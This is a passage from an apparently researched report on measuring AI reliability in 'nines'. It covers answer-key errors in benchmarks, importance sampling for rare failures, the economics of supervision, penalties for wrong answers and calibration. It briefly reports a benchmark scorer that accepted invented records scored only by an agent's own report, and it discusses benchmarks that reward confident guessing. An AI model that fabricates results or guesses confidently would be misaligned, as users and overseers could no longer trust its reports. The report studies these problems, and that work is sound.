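If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that never errs scores 95%, so the ceiling is 1.30 nines. Measured gains shrink well before that point. When a system's true reliability rises from one nine to two, its measured score rises from 0.84 to 1.23, and a third true nine adds only 0.07. Someone who plots these scores against compute would see sharply diminishing returns caused entirely by errors in the answer key.

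If a is zero, wrong answers marked right instead add a constant −log10(1 − b) to the measured nines. Accepting half of all wrong answers, for example, adds 0.30 at every point and leaves the slope unchanged. In extreme cases the score no longer depends on correctness. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* that the scorer of a data-collection benchmark gave invented records the same score, 0.987, as the correct ones, because it checked only the form of the submission and what the agent reported about it.

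In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents with access to the code re-examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share could be higher. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

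If the broken 30% of tasks all rejected correct solutions, no model could score above 70%, or 0.52 nines. The best models had already reached 80.3%, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes, a fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark. Others require details that the instructions never mention, which a model might supply by luck or because it saw the original code in training. Success on SWE-Bench Pro therefore can't be usefully converted into nines. McFadyen and colleagues' curves on 100 of its tasks levelled off at around 67%, which broken tasks may partly explain.

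FrontierMath shows how far an estimate of label errors can be off. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, estimated that about 5% of the problems were faulty, based on a second review of a sample. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

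These errors probably distorted an earlier measurement of returns. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher ran GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. Coverage rose from 29% with one run to 46% with 32, and each doubling of runs added less than the one before. The researcher guessed that coverage would level off below 50% for GPT-5 and below 70% for all existing models together. Allowing 10% for faulty problems, he concluded that about 20% were out of reach. But the later revision changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers (43%). Not every error makes a problem impossible to pass, but many of the problems that seemed out of reach may have had a wrong answer in the key.

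Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction, while their ranking stayed similar. Label errors can thus badly distort the shape of a curve even when they have little effect on a comparison between models. Even with a flawless answer key, a perfect score on the 43 problems left in Tier 4 would show only about 1.2 nines of reliability.

### Searching for failures where they are likely

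Carefully correcting benchmarks helps to a point. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from 15 benchmarks and found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems. But the cleaned sets are too small to measure several nines of reliability.

Kim and colleagues avoided both limits by generating their problems. In May 2026 they published results on nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Each template has a formula that calculates the answer and blanks for names, objects and numbers, which can be filled in to give about 100,000 variants. The formula prevents errors in the answer key, but the wording can still be ambiguous. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A trial counted as a failure if the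 majority vote of K answers was wrong, with K between 4 and 24.

The failures were highly concentrated. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible values. In one of them, the model calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. The researchers used this pattern to find failures faster:

1. They draw a batch of problems with every value of every blank equally likely, run the model and record the failures.
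2. For each blank, they work out how often each value occurs among the failures, and shift the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies. If there are no failures, the probabilities stay the same.
3. They repeat this for ten rounds, weighting each failure to allow for the altered probabilities. This procedure is known as the cross-entropy method.
4. They mix the result with the original even distribution, which supplies at least 10% of the draws, so that no kind of problem disappears from the sample.
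5. They draw the final sample, of 1,000 to a million problems, and weight each failure by its original probability divided by its new one. The average of these weights over all draws estimates the failure rate.

Step 5 is called importance sampling. If the sampler draws 2/7 in half of its problems instead of one in 31, each failure on those problems counts as 2/31 of a failure. The estimate is still correct on average, and it is more precise because it is based on many more failures.

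The gain is the number of problems needed with even sampling, divided by the number needed with this method, for an interval of the same width. Most gains exceeded 2, but the method hardly helped where failures were common and spread out. The largest gain, 156 for Gemini on one template, is an outlier, as the next highest for any combination of model and template was 17.

On a template about the length of a fish, with 16 votes, gpt-oss failed on 0.0254% of problems and Qwen on 0.0614%, or 3.60 and 3.21 nines. Both score above 99.9%, and there is a 42% chance that neither model would fail on any of 1,000 such problems. The 99% intervals extend at most 0.002 percentage points either side of these failure rates, so the difference between the models is real for this template.

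The published failure rates also show how much reliability improved with extra votes, which has rarely been measured at two to four nines. The last column is this report's own arithmetic.

| Model and subject of the template | Failures with 4 votes | Failures with 16 votes | Gain in nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sugar in coffee | 0.295% | 0.020% | 1.16 |
| Gemini, length of a fish | 0.274% | 0.033% | 0.92 |
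| Qwen, length of a fish | 0.150% | 0.061% | 0.39 |
| Qwen, fruit harvest | 0.440% | 0.308% | 0.15 |

Quadrupling the compute removed 93% of the failures in the first row and 30% in the last. Voting removes occasional slips but not mistakes that the model makes almost every time. These figures probably understate the returns, because the votes came from a stored pool of answers to each problem, sampled with replacement to save compute. For Qwen the pool held 16 answers, and 16 votes drawn from it are worth only about eight fresh ones.

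The method assumes that failures cluster on particular values. It is less suited to failures that need an unusual combination of values, because the sampler adjusts each blank separately. It also needs some failures to appear in the early rounds, and at five nines a batch of 100,000 problems has a 37% chance of containing none. The reported gains come from the best settings, which the researchers selected after checking the intervals against a near-exact reference value that a user measuring a new system would not have. Despite the paper's title, no model with observed failures reached even four nines. The bound of 0.00053% for cases without failures is calculated as if redrawn stored answers were fresh runs.

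Other methods address repeated runs of a single prompt. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that 2,000 runs per model typically show no failure, and that measuring the rates directly takes a few hundred thousand. ALE instead alters the model so that the failure becomes common, measures the rate there and extrapolates back, assuming that the logarithm of the rate follows a straight line. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well that assumption holds. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and devotes more of the sampling to partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

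### What a claim about nines has to include

A report that measures returns in nines should state, for each compute budget, the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, the number of failures, an uncertainty interval that allows for failures with shared causes, and the estimated share of correct answers that the scoring marks wrong. Even a very small share can matter. If the scoring records two failures in 1,000 tasks and wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000, about one of those two failures is probably a scoring error.

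## Is a point of success worth more near certainty?

In METR's example, raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. The simplest calculation makes the two steps equal. Suppose a user makes one attempt at a task, and let u_s and u_f be the utility of success and failure, meaning how good each outcome is for that user. With success probability p, expected utility is

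p × u_s + (1 − p) × u_f = u_f + p × (u_s − u_f).

The expected payoff is linear in the success probability p. If success earns $100 and failure costs $300, each percentage point adds $4, whether p is 40% or 95%. Calculations in this section without a named source are this report's own.

Higher stakes make the line steeper but don't bend it. If failure costs $3 million, each point is worth about $30,000 at every value of p. Risk aversion doesn't bend the line either, because with only two outcomes it can only change u_s and u_f. If value is convex in p, the reason must be something this calculation leaves out. Either the user makes more than one attempt, works differently when the system is more reliable, or has preferences that don't follow expected utility.

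People will often pay more to turn a very likely gain into a certain one than for an equal increase in probability in the middle of the range, which psychologists call the certainty effect. This is a weak basis for scoring AI systems, since no system offers certainty and a firm that runs thousands of independent tasks can predict its number of failures fairly well. The stronger arguments for giving more weight to gains near certainty concern how people use the system.

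### When the user can check and try again

Suppose a user can recognise a correct answer at no cost and keeps trying until one appears. If attempts are independent and each costs c, the user needs 1/p attempts on average and pays c/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares models by this expected cost. If a correct answer is worth V, the net value is V − c/p, which is concave in p, so each added point of success is worth less as p rises. If each attempt costs $1, going from 40% to 45% saves 28 cents per correct answer, and going from 95% to 100% saves 5 cents.

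At very low success rates, the user has better options than trying again, so Erol and colleagues cap the cost at the price of a human expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right. If the expert charges $10, the model, at $1 per attempt, saves nothing until p exceeds 10%. Raising p from 10% to 20% then saves $5 per correct answer, more than the $4 saved by raising it from 20% to 100%.

Extra compute raises both the cost of an attempt, c, and the probability of success, p, so it lowers the cost of a correct answer only if p rises by a larger factor than c. If p is already above 50%, it cannot double, so doubling c always raises the cost of a correct answer.

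The same reasoning explains why Erol and colleagues found that majority voting with three and four votes didn't reduce the cost of a correct answer for 2024 models on any of six datasets. Newer models wouldn't change that, because k independent votes cost k times as much as one, while the chance that at least one answer is correct (pass@k) is always less than k × p. A user who can check answers for free does better to check them one at a time and stop at the first correct one. Voting is for users who can't check, and the cost-of-pass formula doesn't describe them.

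Checking an attempt usually costs money too. If each check takes $20 of a person's working time, a correct answer costs (c + 20)/p. The curve keeps its shape, but compute is now a small part of the total. Doubling compute from $1 to $2 raises the cost of a checked attempt from $21 to $22, so a correct answer becomes cheaper if p rises from 90% to 95%. Gains in p near certainty can therefore justify a lot of compute, even for a user whose value is concave in p.

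The answer also depends on what happens after a failure. METR describes a costing rule from GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional work, in which the AI tries once, an expert reviews the result, and a person fixes it if it isn't good enough. The expected cost is the cost of the attempt and the review, plus (1 − p) times the cost of the human work. This is again linear in p, because a failure leads to one repair at a fixed cost instead of an unknown number of further attempts.

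### When every step has to succeed

The best-known argument for convexity comes from economics. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) modelled production as a series of n tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned in the cold. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where qᵢ is the average share of the product's value that survives a worker's performance of task i. Kremer assumed that mistakes are independent and that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several less skilled ones.

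METR's claim holds by a wide margin when one AI system does every step in a chain. If it does each of n steps with success probability p, the chain succeeds with probability p^n, like the all-or-nothing batch of invoices. For ten steps, raising p from 40% to 45% adds 0.0002 to that probability, while raising it from 95% to 100% adds 0.40, about 1,700 times as much.

A point of success is worth more near certainty when the task is one step in a chain, although value is still linear in the success probability of the whole chain. The same benchmark task may be a complete job for one user and a single step for another.

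The system also has to perform several of the steps. If it does one step of ten and people do the rest, the chain's success probability is linear in the system's p, with a slope equal to the product of the other nine success rates. If people succeed 99% of the time at each step, raising p by one point raises the chain's success probability by 0.91 points. If they succeed 90% of the time, the gain is 0.39 points. Kremer's main result relies on this interaction between steps. Firms with skilled workers in every other position gain most from a skilled worker in the remaining one, so they outbid other firms, and the best workers end up together.

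Convexity in p doesn't mean that every nine is worth the same. The next table gives chain success for two lengths. A VentureBeat guest post about enterprise agents also gives the first four ten-step figures.

| Success per step | Ten steps succeed | Gain in points | 1,000 steps succeed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 34.87% | | 0.00% | |
| 99% | 90.44% | 55.6 | 0.00% | 0.0 |
| 99.9% | 99.00% | 8.6 | 36.8% | 36.8 |
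| 99.99% | 99.90% | 0.9 | 90.5% | 53.7 |
| 99.999% | 99.99% | 0.1 | 99.0% | 8.5 |

When reliability per step is measured in nines, chain success rises fastest where the average chain contains one failed step, which is at one nine for ten-step chains and three nines for 1,000-step chains. Well beyond this point, each extra nine is worth about a tenth as much as the one before. A user with ten-step chains who scored systems in nines would therefore overrate progress from three nines to four, even though value is convex in p up to p = 1.

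The formula p^n also assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Suppose a check after each of the ten steps finds every failure and allows one retry. The chain then succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)²)^10. Raising p from 40% to 45% adds 1.6 points to the chain's success rate, from 70% to 75% adds 13.5, and from 95% to 100% adds 2.5. One retry per step therefore moves the largest gains from the top of the range to the middle.

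Kremer also considers production in which work is checked between steps. One of Rembrandt's assistants would prepare the canvas, another would paint most of the figure, and Rembrandt would add the face and hands only if the work so far was acceptable. In this version, the most reliable workers take the last steps, where a mistake destroys the most prior work.

If an automatic check at the end rejects bad products and the firm can start over as often as it likes, profit per good product is concave in p, the success rate of each step, above break-even, even for a long chain. Ten steps at $1 each then cost 10/p^10 per good product, so a product worth $100 breaks even at p = 79%. Going from 80% to 85% saves $42 per product, while going from 95% to 100% saves $7. The O-ring argument is therefore strongest for chains that get one try and whose mistakes go unnoticed until the damage is done, such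 as the steps of an agent that sends payments or deletes records.

### When reliability replaces supervision

A user who knows how reliable a system is can decide how closely to supervise it. Suppose a task is worth $100 when someone completes it correctly, and the user can choose among these ways of working:

- Doing it by hand takes $60 of labour and nets 40.
- With AI and review, a person spends $15 checking the result and redoes the task for $60 if it is wrong. The net value is 100 − 15 − 60(1 − p), or 25 + 60p.
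- With AI and no review, success brings 100 and an undetected failure costs 300, which gives 400p − 300.

The value of each option is linear in p, and the user picks the best one. Below 25%, the user works by hand, so an extra point of AI reliability is worth nothing. From 25% to about 95.6%, the user reviews the AI's work, and a point is worth $0.60. Above that, the user drops the review, and a point is worth $4. The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, so this argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

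Raising the success rate from 40% to 45% adds $3, and raising it from 95% to 100% adds $18. Both steps save $3 because fewer tasks have to be redone. The second step saves another $15 because the user can stop paying for review at 100%. If review were free, both steps would be worth $3.

The saving requires knowing that the error rate is below 4.4%. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 68 independent trials without a failure. Until there is evidence, the system will still get reviewed, even if its error rate is already below 4.4%.

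Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch nine failures in ten and each missed one costs 300, the upper switch hardly moves, to 95.1%, but AI with review now beats working by hand only above 52%, so the step from 40% to 45% becomes worthless. *READY or Not* (2026) tested rules for deciding which cases an enterprise agent hands to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of reviewed cases by 23 percentage points. At 80%, 311 of the 496 rules sent every case to a person, and no rule that left any work to the agent exceeded 77.5% reliability.

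The result also depends on what the user does after rejecting an answer. The table compares the user above, who redoes the task by hand, with one who has the AI try again, at $15 per review, until an answer passes. The second user's net value with review is 100 − 15/p.

| Change in success probability | Gain if a person redoes the task | Gain if the AI tries again |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 45% | $3.0 | $4.2 |
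| 70% to 75% | $3.0 | $1.4 |
| 90% to 95% | $3.0 | $0.9 |
| 95% to 100% | $18.0 | $15.8 |

For the second user, a point of success is valuable at low success rates, loses value as the rate rises, and becomes very valuable once review is no longer worthwhile. A log-odds utility function also changes from concave to convex, but always at 50%, whereas here the change happens at 96% and depends on the costs of review and failure. The second column also assumes that attempts are independent. In practice, a rejected answer is evidence that the task is hard for the AI, which is a good reason to hand it to a person.

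Several recent economic models contain the same kind of choice. *UpBench* (2025) holds reliability fixed and varies the value of the task. AI alone is best for low-value tasks, AI with human feedback for medium-value tasks, and people alone for the most valuable ones. The more expensive method is worth using when the value of the task exceeds the extra cost divided by the extra probability of success. If a $15 review raises success from 95% to 99%, it is worth using on tasks worth more than $375.

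A switch can also occur far below certainty. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers a step that, taken alone, a person does more efficiently than AI. In its worked example, the firm still hands that step and the next one to AI once the AI's success probability reaches about 43%, because the manual work saved then outweighs the added risk of failure. A rise from 40% to 45% therefore changes how people at such a firm work.

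Two other models give reason to doubt that users will often reach the steep part at the top. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), partial automation is often cheapest even in the long run, because moving from partial to full automation is disproportionately expensive for many tasks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares decision quality and concludes that AI alone would never be best if people combined its advice with their own knowledge perfectly. In this model, AI alone does better above some level of capability only because people make mistakes, such as treating the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap. The model leaves out the cost of the person's time, which causes the switch in the example above.

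### What each further nine is worth

Even a user who stops supervising at high success rates gains less from each nine than from the one before. In the $100 example with manual rework, the second nine (going from 90% to 99%) adds $17, the third adds $3.60 and the fourth adds $0.36. The reason is easiest to see when the amount of work and the harm per failure are both fixed.

Suppose a firm runs a million tasks a year and each failure costs $10. The third nine prevents 9,000 failures and saves $90,000, while the fourth prevents 900 and saves $9,000. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's book on running large online services, makes the same calculation for a service with $1 million in revenue and equally valuable requests. Raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% earns $900, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than that.

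Each nine is worth the same only if the number of tasks multiplied by the harm per failure grows tenfold whenever the error rate falls tenfold. For the fourth nine to be worth as much as the third, the firm above would need ten million tasks, or failures that cost $100, by the time it reached three nines. If that growth continued with each nine, its expected losses would never fall.

This can happen if people entrust more important work to a more reliable system. Suppose AI saves $10 on every task it does without supervision. A task is then worth delegating if the error rate times the cost of a failure is below $10. At 99% reliability, that includes tasks where a failure costs up to $1,000, and at 99.9%, up to $10,000. If there are 1,000 tasks in each tenfold range of failure cost, each additional nine makes another 1,000 tasks worth delegating and adds about $10,000, so the number of nines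 measures value well under these assumptions.

That is a strong assumption about the world's supply of tasks. If each tenfold range contains only a tenth as many tasks as the range below, each additional nine is again worth about a tenth as much as the one before. Which pattern is closer to the truth is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between industries. Users may also delegate longer tasks as reliability improves, which raises the separate question of how success converts into task length.

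Stakes can rise for reasons unrelated to reliability. Fogelson and colleagues consider misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer or user intended, by models that can do more damage each year. If the harm per incident grows by a factor r annually, expected harm in year t is proportional to ε × r^t, where ε is the frequency of incidents. If the harm per incident doubles every year, the frequency has to fall tenfold every 3.3 years to keep expected harm constant. Each incident therefore matters more as time passes, but at any given date expected harm is still proportional to ε, so value is linear in p rather than convex, with a slope that increases each year.

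### How many nines a system needs

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, popularised the phrase "march of nines" in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that every further nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that his team had gained two or three nines in about five years. His claim is about the work each nine takes, though people sometimes cite it as an argument that all nines are equally valuable. In the fixed-volume example, if each nine costs $50,000 of work, the firm should pay for the third but not the fourth.

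Karpathy said the long march applies only to work where failure does too much harm to tolerate. He included production software, where any mistake may open a security hole, and excluded casual programming. Patel added that, by his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, but a coding agent produces code constantly and would do the same amount of work much sooner. An error rate that is acceptable per task can therefore mean many failures a month. Karpathy also suspected that driverless taxis depend on more remote human help than passengers realise. If so, even their operators haven't yet eliminated human supervision.

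Others doubt that each additional nine takes the same resources to reach. Google warns that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the one before. For test-time compute, the calculation for tasks spread evenly in difficulty showed that each additional nine requires ten times as many attempts, even with a perfect checker. If each nine is also worth a tenth as much as the one before, the return on a unit of compute falls a hundredfold with each nine.

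Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give a more specific target in *New Paper*, a post about their study of agent reliability. They argue that autonomous use in high-stakes settings needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track to get there. Like Karpathy, they expect each nine to be about as hard as the last. They say tools whose output a person reviews can be less reliable, which they call a reliability "discount".

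The supervision example suggests when their range is right. Dropping review saves money once the error rate is below roughly the cost of a review divided by the cost of an undetected failure. The break-even point is three nines if a failure costs 1,000 times as much as a review, and five nines if it costs 100,000 times as much. If a review costs $15, those failures cost $15,000 and $1.5 million. Plenty of industrial and financial decisions fall in that range, but most office work doesn't. Such a requirement also implies that value rises sharply around the threshold and little beyond it, rather than equally with every nine.

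Engineers who run online services often argue for stopping earlier. Google points out that a person using a 99% reliable smartphone can't tell whether a service works 99.99% or 99.999% of the time. Phone and service together succeed 98.990% of the time in the first case and 98.999% in the second, so adding a nine to the service's reliability adds only 0.004 nines to the reliability the user sees. Google therefore treats an availability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because effort beyond it would delay new features that users would notice.

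This argument works when value depends on what a user notices, but it is weaker when every failure causes a loss. The unreliable phone blocks only 1% of the additional successful requests, so a business that loses money on each failed request gains almost as much from the better service as it would if phones were perfect. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017), in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, also from Google, name antilock brakes and pacemakers as exceptions to the rule that users can't tell the difference.

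The same article gives a reason to make components more reliable than the service that depends on them. A typical service has five to ten critical dependencies, and a failure in any of them brings it down. Google's rule of thumb is that each should have one more nine than the service. For a service with a 99.99% target, five dependencies at 99.999% use up half of the permitted 53 minutes of downtime a year. This is the O-ring argument again, so an AI model behind a chat window may need fewer nines than the same model inside a payment system that has to work 99.99% of the time.

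All these figures count failures equally, however serious they are. *It's time to be right*, an essay by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, predicts that defects will limit the use of agents more than capability does, and sorts defects by frequency and seriousness. Frequent minor defects are acceptable for throwaway scripts and summaries of unimportant emails. Rare but serious ones restrict an agent to experts who can find and repair the damage. Everybody can use an agent only when its defects are rare and minor. If that is right, use grows with reliability, as it must if each nine is worth the same, but only where the remaining failures are minor.

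*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) goes further and argues that raising average reliability does nothing for adoption while catastrophic outcomes remain plausible. It proposes using the agent's environment to limit what the agent can damage. In the supervision example, lowering the cost of an undetected failure from $15,000 to $300 reduces the reliability needed for unsupervised work from 99.9% to 95.6%. This has the same effect on the decision to drop review as adding 1.6 nines of reliability, and it requires no extra compute.

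## How should wrong answers and declined questions count?

Many systems can reply "I don't know" instead of guessing. A pass-or-fail score gives that reply and a wrong answer the same zero, although their consequences can differ greatly. A doctor who gets no suggestion from a diagnostic tool can order another test, while one who trusts a wrong suggestion may start the wrong treatment. Calculations in this section without a cited source are our own.

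Counting only the questions that the system answers isn't enough either, as METR warns. The answer rate is the share of questions that the system answers, and answered accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the ordinary pass rate. (Researchers often call the answer rate "coverage", but it is unrelated to the coverage of repeated attempts.)

Answered accuracy and answer rate can each rise at the expense of the other. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on 40 of 100 questions and 30% of the time on the other 60, and can distinguish the two groups. If it answers every question, it gets 56 right and 44 wrong. If it declines the 60 harder ones, its answered accuracy rises from 56% to 95%, or from 0.36 to 1.30 nines, even though its ability to answer the questions has not changed. Its answer rate falls to 40% and its pass rate to 38%.

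### The answering threshold

A scoring rule can combine the two numbers by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −r for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability q, its expected score is

q − r(1 − q),

which is above zero when q > r/(1 + r). Below that threshold, declining is better. The condition can also be written as q/(1 − q) > r, so the system should answer when its log-odds of being right exceed ln r. The table shows the threshold for four penalties, with the total scores of the 100-question system.

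| Penalty r | Answer if confidence exceeds | Threshold in nines | Threshold in log-odds | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers the easier 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | none | 56 | 38 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 | 0 | 12 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 2.20 | −340 | 20 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 1.32 | 3.00 | −824 | −2 |

At a penalty of 20, even the easier questions fall just short of the threshold, and the system does best by declining everything.

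Declining can be worth more or less than zero. If it is worth d, the threshold becomes (r + d)/(1 + r). In the earlier $100 example, an undetected failure costs $300 and doing the task by hand nets $40. In units of $100, r is 3 and d is 0.4, so a user who can't review the AI's work should rely on it only if its success probability is above 85%, rather than 75%. If declining causes a harmful delay, d is negative and the threshold falls.

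The option to decline makes value convex in q, as the option to stop reviewing did. With a penalty of 1, raising confidence from 40% to 45% adds no points, because the system should decline either way. Raising it from 95% to 100% adds 0.1 points, or a full point if the penalty is 20.

Extra compute can therefore be useful even if it doesn't raise the pass rate. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. After longer reasoning it gives the same answers, but it can now identify 50 that are certainly right. Of the other 50, ten are right. Success probability, nines and log-odds are unchanged. The best achievable score stays at 60 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but rises from 20 to 50 if each wrong answer loses 1 point, and from 0 to 50 if each loses 20.

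### Two models under three penalties

In *Is That Your Final Answer?*, Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) tested whether longer reasoning has this effect. They ran two open 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek's R1-32B and the s1 model described earlier, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. They varied the reasoning budget from 500 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 100 and enforced it with the method from the s1 experiments.

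They measured confidence by the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. The system submitted an answer only if this probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95. They scored the results under three rules. "Exam Odds" has no penalty for a wrong answer, "Jeopardy Odds", named after the final wager in the quiz show, has a penalty of 1, and "High-Stakes Odds" has a penalty of 20.

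When wrong answers carried no penalty and the models answered every question, both improved with compute at about the same rate. Under Jeopardy Odds, the 0.95 threshold greatly improved both models' scores, and R1 scored well above s1 at larger compute budgets. Their scores also differed under the High-Stakes rule at high thresholds. R1's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than s1's did, and its average confidence in right answers grew with the budget. Converting the pass rates into nines or log-odds would not have revealed this difference, because the pass rates were similar.

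At high thresholds, accuracy on answered questions sometimes fell as compute rose. Jurayj and colleagues attribute this to the system answering more questions. With little compute, only a few answers clear the threshold, and nearly all are right. As compute increases, the system also answers harder questions and gets some of them wrong.

Suppose a system first answers five questions, all correctly, and with more compute answers 20, of which 17 are right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers falls from 100% to 85%. The 15 additional answers include 12 right and three wrong, so they raise the total score if the penalty per wrong answer is below 4. With a penalty of 1, the score rises from 5 to 14, but with a penalty of 20, it falls from 5 to −43. If the system gave all 20 answers with more than 95% confidence, an accuracy of 85% would suggest that it is overconfident.

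The experiment is small, and penalties increase the sampling error. Under High-Stakes Odds, changing one right answer to a wrong one lowers the score by 21 points, out of a possible 30. Even 30 correct answers would be compatible with an error rate of 9.5%, twice what is tolerable under that rule. The researchers used only one measure of confidence and don't claim that 0.95 is the best threshold. The best threshold for a perfectly calibrated model under Jeopardy Odds would be 0.5. Both models date from early 2025, so their scores are of historical interest.

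The scoring rules also leave out the cost of compute. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), which builds on this experiment, considers that cost instead of the penalty for errors.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

If a wrong answer and a declined question both score zero, guessing can never lower the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argues that this helps to explain why language models still state falsehoods confidently after training designed to reduce them. Of the ten popular evaluations it examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. A developer optimising for such tests will favour a model that guesses over an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. How much of the problem this incentive explains is an empirical question.

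They propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. This is the threshold formula solved for the penalty, so a target of 50% means a penalty of 1 and a target of 90% a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly so that a model can adjust how often it answers. The same model may then score best at every target. If the target is hidden, higher penalties favor models that decline more often. They prefer changing established benchmarks to adding new ones, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They acknowledge that the rule penalizes all errors equally and leaves out partial answers and hedging.

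*I-CALM* (2026) tests a similar idea on GPT-5 mini and two other models, using prompts that state the payoffs for answering and declining.

### Penalised scores for current models

Artificial Analysis runs a factual benchmark with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Models worked without tools and were prompted to answer only if they were confident. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and partly correct answers count as zero.

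GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy in that first test, at 39%. But it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining them, so its net score was about −10. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

By October 2026 the leading models scored well above zero, and the penalty for wrong answers still changed their order. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Its published figures imply that it gets about 59% right and about 5% wrong.

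Fable is therefore better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. With a penalty of 20, both would score far below zero, so a user would be better off using neither. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model told about the higher penalty might decline more often.

The published rankings also allow a few comparisons between effort levels:

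- Claude Opus 5 had a net score of 35 at the second-highest setting and 37 at the highest, according to an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Its accuracy rose from 60% to 61%.
- GPT-6 Astra scored 44 at "high" effort and 43 at the next level up, in a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.
- Claude Opus 5.5 is second on net score in version 1.1, with 48 at maximum effort. The setting below it is third on accuracy, with 66%, and maximum effort isn't among the top three. Maximum effort therefore seems to have reduced wrong answers without raising accuracy, a gain that a pass rate would not show.

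These differences are one or two rounded points, so they are weak evidence about returns to compute. The change between generations was much larger. Artificial Analysis reports that, at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra gave wrong answers to 51% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was no lower.

### Does more reasoning improve calibration?

The answering threshold works only if confidence matches accuracy. When a system is calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Studies disagree on whether more reasoning narrows that gap, partly because they vary different factors.

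The most favourable evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six open reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, one pair of models had nearly the same accuracy (72% and 73%), but the calibration error was 13 points without long reasoning and 4 points with it.

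They also interrupted the reasoning at ten-percent intervals and asked for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily, even though their accuracy changed little. Removing the passages where a model explored alternatives or backtracked made calibration worse. But forcing a model to continue by appending "Wait" didn't reliably improve calibration, so the benefit seems to depend on what the model does with the tokens.

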